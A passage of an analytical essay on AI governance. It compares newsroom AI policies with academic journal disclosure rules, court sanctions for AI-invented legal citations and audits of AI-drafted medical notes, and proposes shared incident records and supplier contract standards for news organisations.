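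The objection has legal support in both Europe and the United States. The Council of Europe noted in 2023 guidance that the European Convention on Human Rights' protection of free expression extends to communication technologies that help journalists do their work. A state must therefore justify restricting a newsroom's tools. The legal obstacle to such restrictions is greater in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to publish. A publisher could use similar reasoning against a law that made it print AI labels or prescribed how it edited an article.

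Supporters of regulation can reply that a label is a much smaller burden than a politician's article. It states a fact about how the text was produced, takes up one line and favours no political view. Publishers already answer to the law for libel, copyright and, in many countries, disguised advertising, and these laws have not put governments in charge of editing. Voluntary rules also cannot bind the owners of an AI content farm, who can refuse to join a press council, employ no union members and ignore the standards on their own website, as Brown Brothers Media seems to have done for months.

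The reply is convincing for simple disclosure duties but much less convincing for rules about the quality of editing. The European exemption is a reasonable compromise as long as authorities ask only whether a review took place and who was responsible. A short record with a name, a time and the approved version could establish both without exposing a source. If authorities also judge whether the review was good enough, they will be assessing editorial decisions, and the objection will be much stronger. They would catch more careless publishers, but they would also have a reason to read a newsroom's notes.

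## Whether the newsroom model can work in other sectors

Hospitals, law firms, universities and employers also use AI systems they did not build, and could govern these systems through their own policies. The argument for this is that deployers can write good rules because they know how they will use a system and their profession already has standards to apply. It also assumes that they have a reason to follow the rules, because breaking them would damage their reputation, and that they can keep the rules up to date, because internal rules can change faster than law.

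### Four premises and their weak points

A newsroom knows things that OpenAI cannot, such as whether a sentence will end up in a notebook or on a front page. But any deployer also needs to know how its tools work and which ones its staff use. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, found that academic publishers' AI policies often describe the technology wrongly. Two of them warn that a model's information on a topic may be incomplete because its training ended on a certain date, but overlook that many systems now look up current sources. Managers can also be wrong about which tools their staff use. Claudia Báez, who works with newsrooms in Latin America, told CNTI that journalists there often use personal AI accounts without oversight. She cites the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

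The second premise holds for old questions. AP could tell staff to treat AI output as unvetted source material because every reporter knew how to vet a source. But much professional knowledge is tacit. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) held workshops for *Editorial Alignment* at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was designing an AI interface. They argue that an experienced editor may see at once that a text falls short but be unable to state the principle in advance. The editors had to work through AI-written examples before they could produce a written standard. A profession may also have no shared answer to a new question, as the five conflicting decisions on AI-polished articles showed.

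Reputation is the weakest premise because it depends on somebody noticing. The audit of American newspapers flagged thousands of articles that had caused no scandal. Good behaviour may also go unrewarded, since a newsroom that labels its AI use may lose trust to one that stays silent. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI failures, told Basu in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

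Management can change internal rules quickly, whether to improve or weaken them. AP rewrote its standards within three years, while the EU's disclosure duty took effect only in August 2026. But many organisations barely change theirs. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, traced the policies of four major computing societies and found between one and four changes since early 2023, all minor. If the people who build AI rarely update their rules in any major way, hospitals may not do better.

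Legal responses can also be quick. In June 2023, two months before AP issued its first standards on generative AI, a New York judge fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. This required no new legislation because lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court.

### Academic journals

Researchers have tested journal policies on a much larger scale than newsroom policies. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had an AI policy. Nearly all of these required authors to disclose AI use, while 27 journals banned it and two allowed it without disclosure.

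He and Bu used a statistical method that estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains without classifying individual papers. The share rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Three other detection methods gave the same result.

This does not show that authors broke the rules. Among journals that allowed AI, 96.8 percent let authors use it for writing and editing, so most policies were never meant to reduce its use. Disclosure is a better test of the policies, and the results are worse. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate was rising but was still only 0.43 percent in early 2025, about a fortieth of the estimated share of AI text.

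About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy. Since about 70 percent of journals have one, this is roughly the share we would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure. But the sample is small, and He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to matter.

Many authors may have thought they had nothing to declare. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the 5,229 academics surveyed by *Nature* considered AI editing and translation acceptable in at least some circumstances. A critic of the study, quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, blames publishers for exempting "light editing" without defining its limits. Newsrooms that require disclosure only of "substantial" use have the same problem.

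Mohapatra and Pruthi found much higher disclosure rates at two computing conferences. Authors disclosed AI use in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40 percent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. The conferences' rules don't fully explain the higher rates, because computer scientists tend to be more open about AI than other researchers and most of these papers are newer than the ones He and Bu searched. Authors mostly disclosed polishing text and editing code, but the 109 researchers in a survey considered it more important to disclose help with designing the research. In 98 percent of the EMNLP statements and 77 percent of the ICLR ones, authors did not accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

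Disclosure also does not make a paper accurate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 papers were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but a reviewer gains almost nothing by checking sixty of them. In May 2026 arXiv, the largest host of preprints, announced that it would ban authors for a year over invented references, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The ban gives authors more to lose, but arXiv can apply it only when someone finds an invented reference.

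### Courts and invented cases

In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name was on a false opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes the case in its database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

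Worldwide, American and Canadian counts show how quickly such decisions multiplied. The worldwide figures come from Charlotin's database, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a legal data company, used the same database to count American cases involving lawyers, and Law360 Canada published a separate Canadian count.

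| Decisions on invented material | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Not given | About 640, as counted that December | 1,390 by late November |
| United States, involving lawyers | 14 | 207 | 361 by 12 October |
| Canada | 7 | 80 | 24 by 10 March |

The worldwide number of cases may now be falling. It was 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. Part of the fall is probably due to the delay before new cases reach the database. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, but the figures Robert reports imply that it now holds about 940 from before 2026. If the counts for recent quarters grow similarly, the decline will look smaller.

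The penalties for lawyers are usually modest. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American cases in which lawyers had to pay, although one Oregon case cost more than $110,000. Judges can also suspend lawyers or remove them from cases, powers that no press council has. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A federal judge also removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered costs of up to $10,000, as reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

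Courts can order lawyers who file false citations to pay the opposing lawyers who find them. In a New York case, the judge ended the case as a sanction and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An opponent already reads a filing closely, can look up a citation in minutes, and may win the case and recover the cost of checking. The filing also names a lawyer who must answer for it. Rival newspapers sometimes have a similar motive to check each other's work, but they cannot make anyone pay for a false quotation.

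This arrangement exposes errors better than it prevents them. *Mata* was famous among American lawyers by the end of 2023, yet cases involving such errors rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. Lawyers were also using AI much more, so the increase might have been larger without the threat of penalties. The counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or were never challenged. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

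Courts can also give internal policies some legal value. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had a written AI policy, over 200 trained staff and an AI subcommittee, which he chaired. The court did not penalise the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself. This gives other firms a good reason to write policies and train staff, though some may do only enough to impress a judge.

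The outside check fails when the opponent and the judge both miss the error. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia appeals court had to cancel an order in favour of a party who had apparently relied on invented cases. The errors are also becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A search will show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument. Professional tools do not remove this work, since legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

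### Four conditions, applied to medical notes

Four conditions affect whether a deployer's own rules are likely to work. The table compares them across news, academic journals, courts and medical notes. Doctors increasingly produce these notes with software that listens to a consultation and writes a draft.

| Condition | News | Academic journals | Courts | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output public? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
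| Can the people affected notice errors? | Often, if the error is about them | Rarely | Yes, the opposing side can | Only if the patient reads the note |
| Can anyone impose a penalty? | The employer, and in some places a union, press council or regulator | The journal or preprint host | The judge | Regulators and courts, if they learn of the error |
| Do the rules cover suppliers? | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom, since the lawyer is responsible whatever the tool | Sometimes, through public purchasing |

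Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking a blood thinner in March, but the software writes in the note that she still takes it. The doctor, who has another patient waiting, checks only that the note makes sense and signs it. Six months later, a surgeon relies on the note. The first two premises hold, because the doctor knows the context and medicine has strict standards for records. But concern for reputation doesn't help catch the error, because no reader, rival or opponent ever sees the note.

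The best evidence on AI note-taking tools for doctors comes from an official audit. According to a Canadian Broadcasting report of May 2026, reposted in home.social's *#aihallucinations*, tools intended for doctors in Ontario produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, a problem that emerged during the province's procurement process. A public buyer can therefore examine suppliers in a way that few newsrooms can, though this helps only if it acts on what it finds.

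A hospital that copied a newsroom policy would get a list of permitted uses and an instruction to check the output. It would still need a substitute for the public, who can spot errors in published stories. Someone other than the treating doctor could compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations. If 2 percent of notes contained a serious error, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The hospital would have to keep the recordings for a short time, with the patients' consent, and protect them carefully. It could also show patients their notes before they leave, which costs less and would catch the error about the blood thinner, though not a mistake in a technical term.

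An audit of this kind also needs to lead to action when it finds serious errors. The hospital could report them to the supplier and to a health regulator, and its contract could let it stop using the tool. Without such arrangements, a medical AI policy would depend on tired doctors checking their own notes, which is a weaker safeguard than an ordinary newspaper has.

### Shared records and standards for news

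News organisations could also fix some weaknesses in their own model by working together, most simply by keeping a common record of failures. The AI Incident Database collects incidents from every sector, and its organisers want a network of linked databases, because without a shared record "every product team starts from zero". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* makes the related argument that errors from generative AI make it harder for news organisations to understand and change their own work, and that their freedom depends partly on being able to do so.

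Press Gazette's running list is journalism's closest equivalent to such a record, but it contains mostly failures that became public. A better one would also accept confidential reports of errors that editors caught before publication, including the tool used, the task and the check that worked. If newsrooms reported 100 incidents a year and each took a day to verify and write up, the work would take less than half of one person's time. Persuading newsrooms to report embarrassing errors would be harder, and they would probably insist on anonymity.

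Provenance standards such as C2PA need wider cooperation. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, brings together the agencies, publishers and software companies that would have to adopt them. Most of the work is in changing cameras, editing programs and publishing systems so that they keep a file's history. The benefit is greatest for pictures, because a provenance record can show that a photograph has been altered but not whether a politician said the words quoted in an article.

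AP and Reuters also want a shared standard that would let newsroom AI tools exchange information (Kunova, 2026, *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?*). A group of broadcasters, agencies and suppliers spent six months developing one, the Story Object Model, which IBC's *2026 Accelerator Incubator* (2026) describes as an open standard for the context of a story. A planning tool, a publishing system and an AI service may now each hold a different part of that context, and journalists have to remember the rest. Prensario notes a precedent, a 1998 protocol that let live production equipment from different makers work together.

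The model is meant more for efficiency than for oversight, but newsrooms could use it for both. If each quotation carried a link to its recording and the name of the person who checked it, an editor would see at once that the Poilievre quotation had neither. The six months of design are only part of the work, since every supplier must then build the standard into its products and journalists must fill in the information.

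Supplier requirements would address the largest gap in newsroom policies. CNTI suggests purchasing rules that identify the risks of each use, especially to private and confidential material. It also cites early research on a language model that news organisations would build and govern together. A shared model would be by far the most expensive proposal, as few publishers can afford to build even their own tools.

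A common set of contract terms would be much cheaper, since the main expense would be lawyers' time. The terms could require suppliers to give notice before changing a model, let newsrooms test the new version first, and tell all customers when one of them finds a serious fault. A single newspaper has little power to demand this, but a group might. The Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News have already formed a coalition to press AI companies for common standards on the use of their journalism, according to IBC. Its members could also use it to negotiate over the AI products they buy, if competition law allows it.
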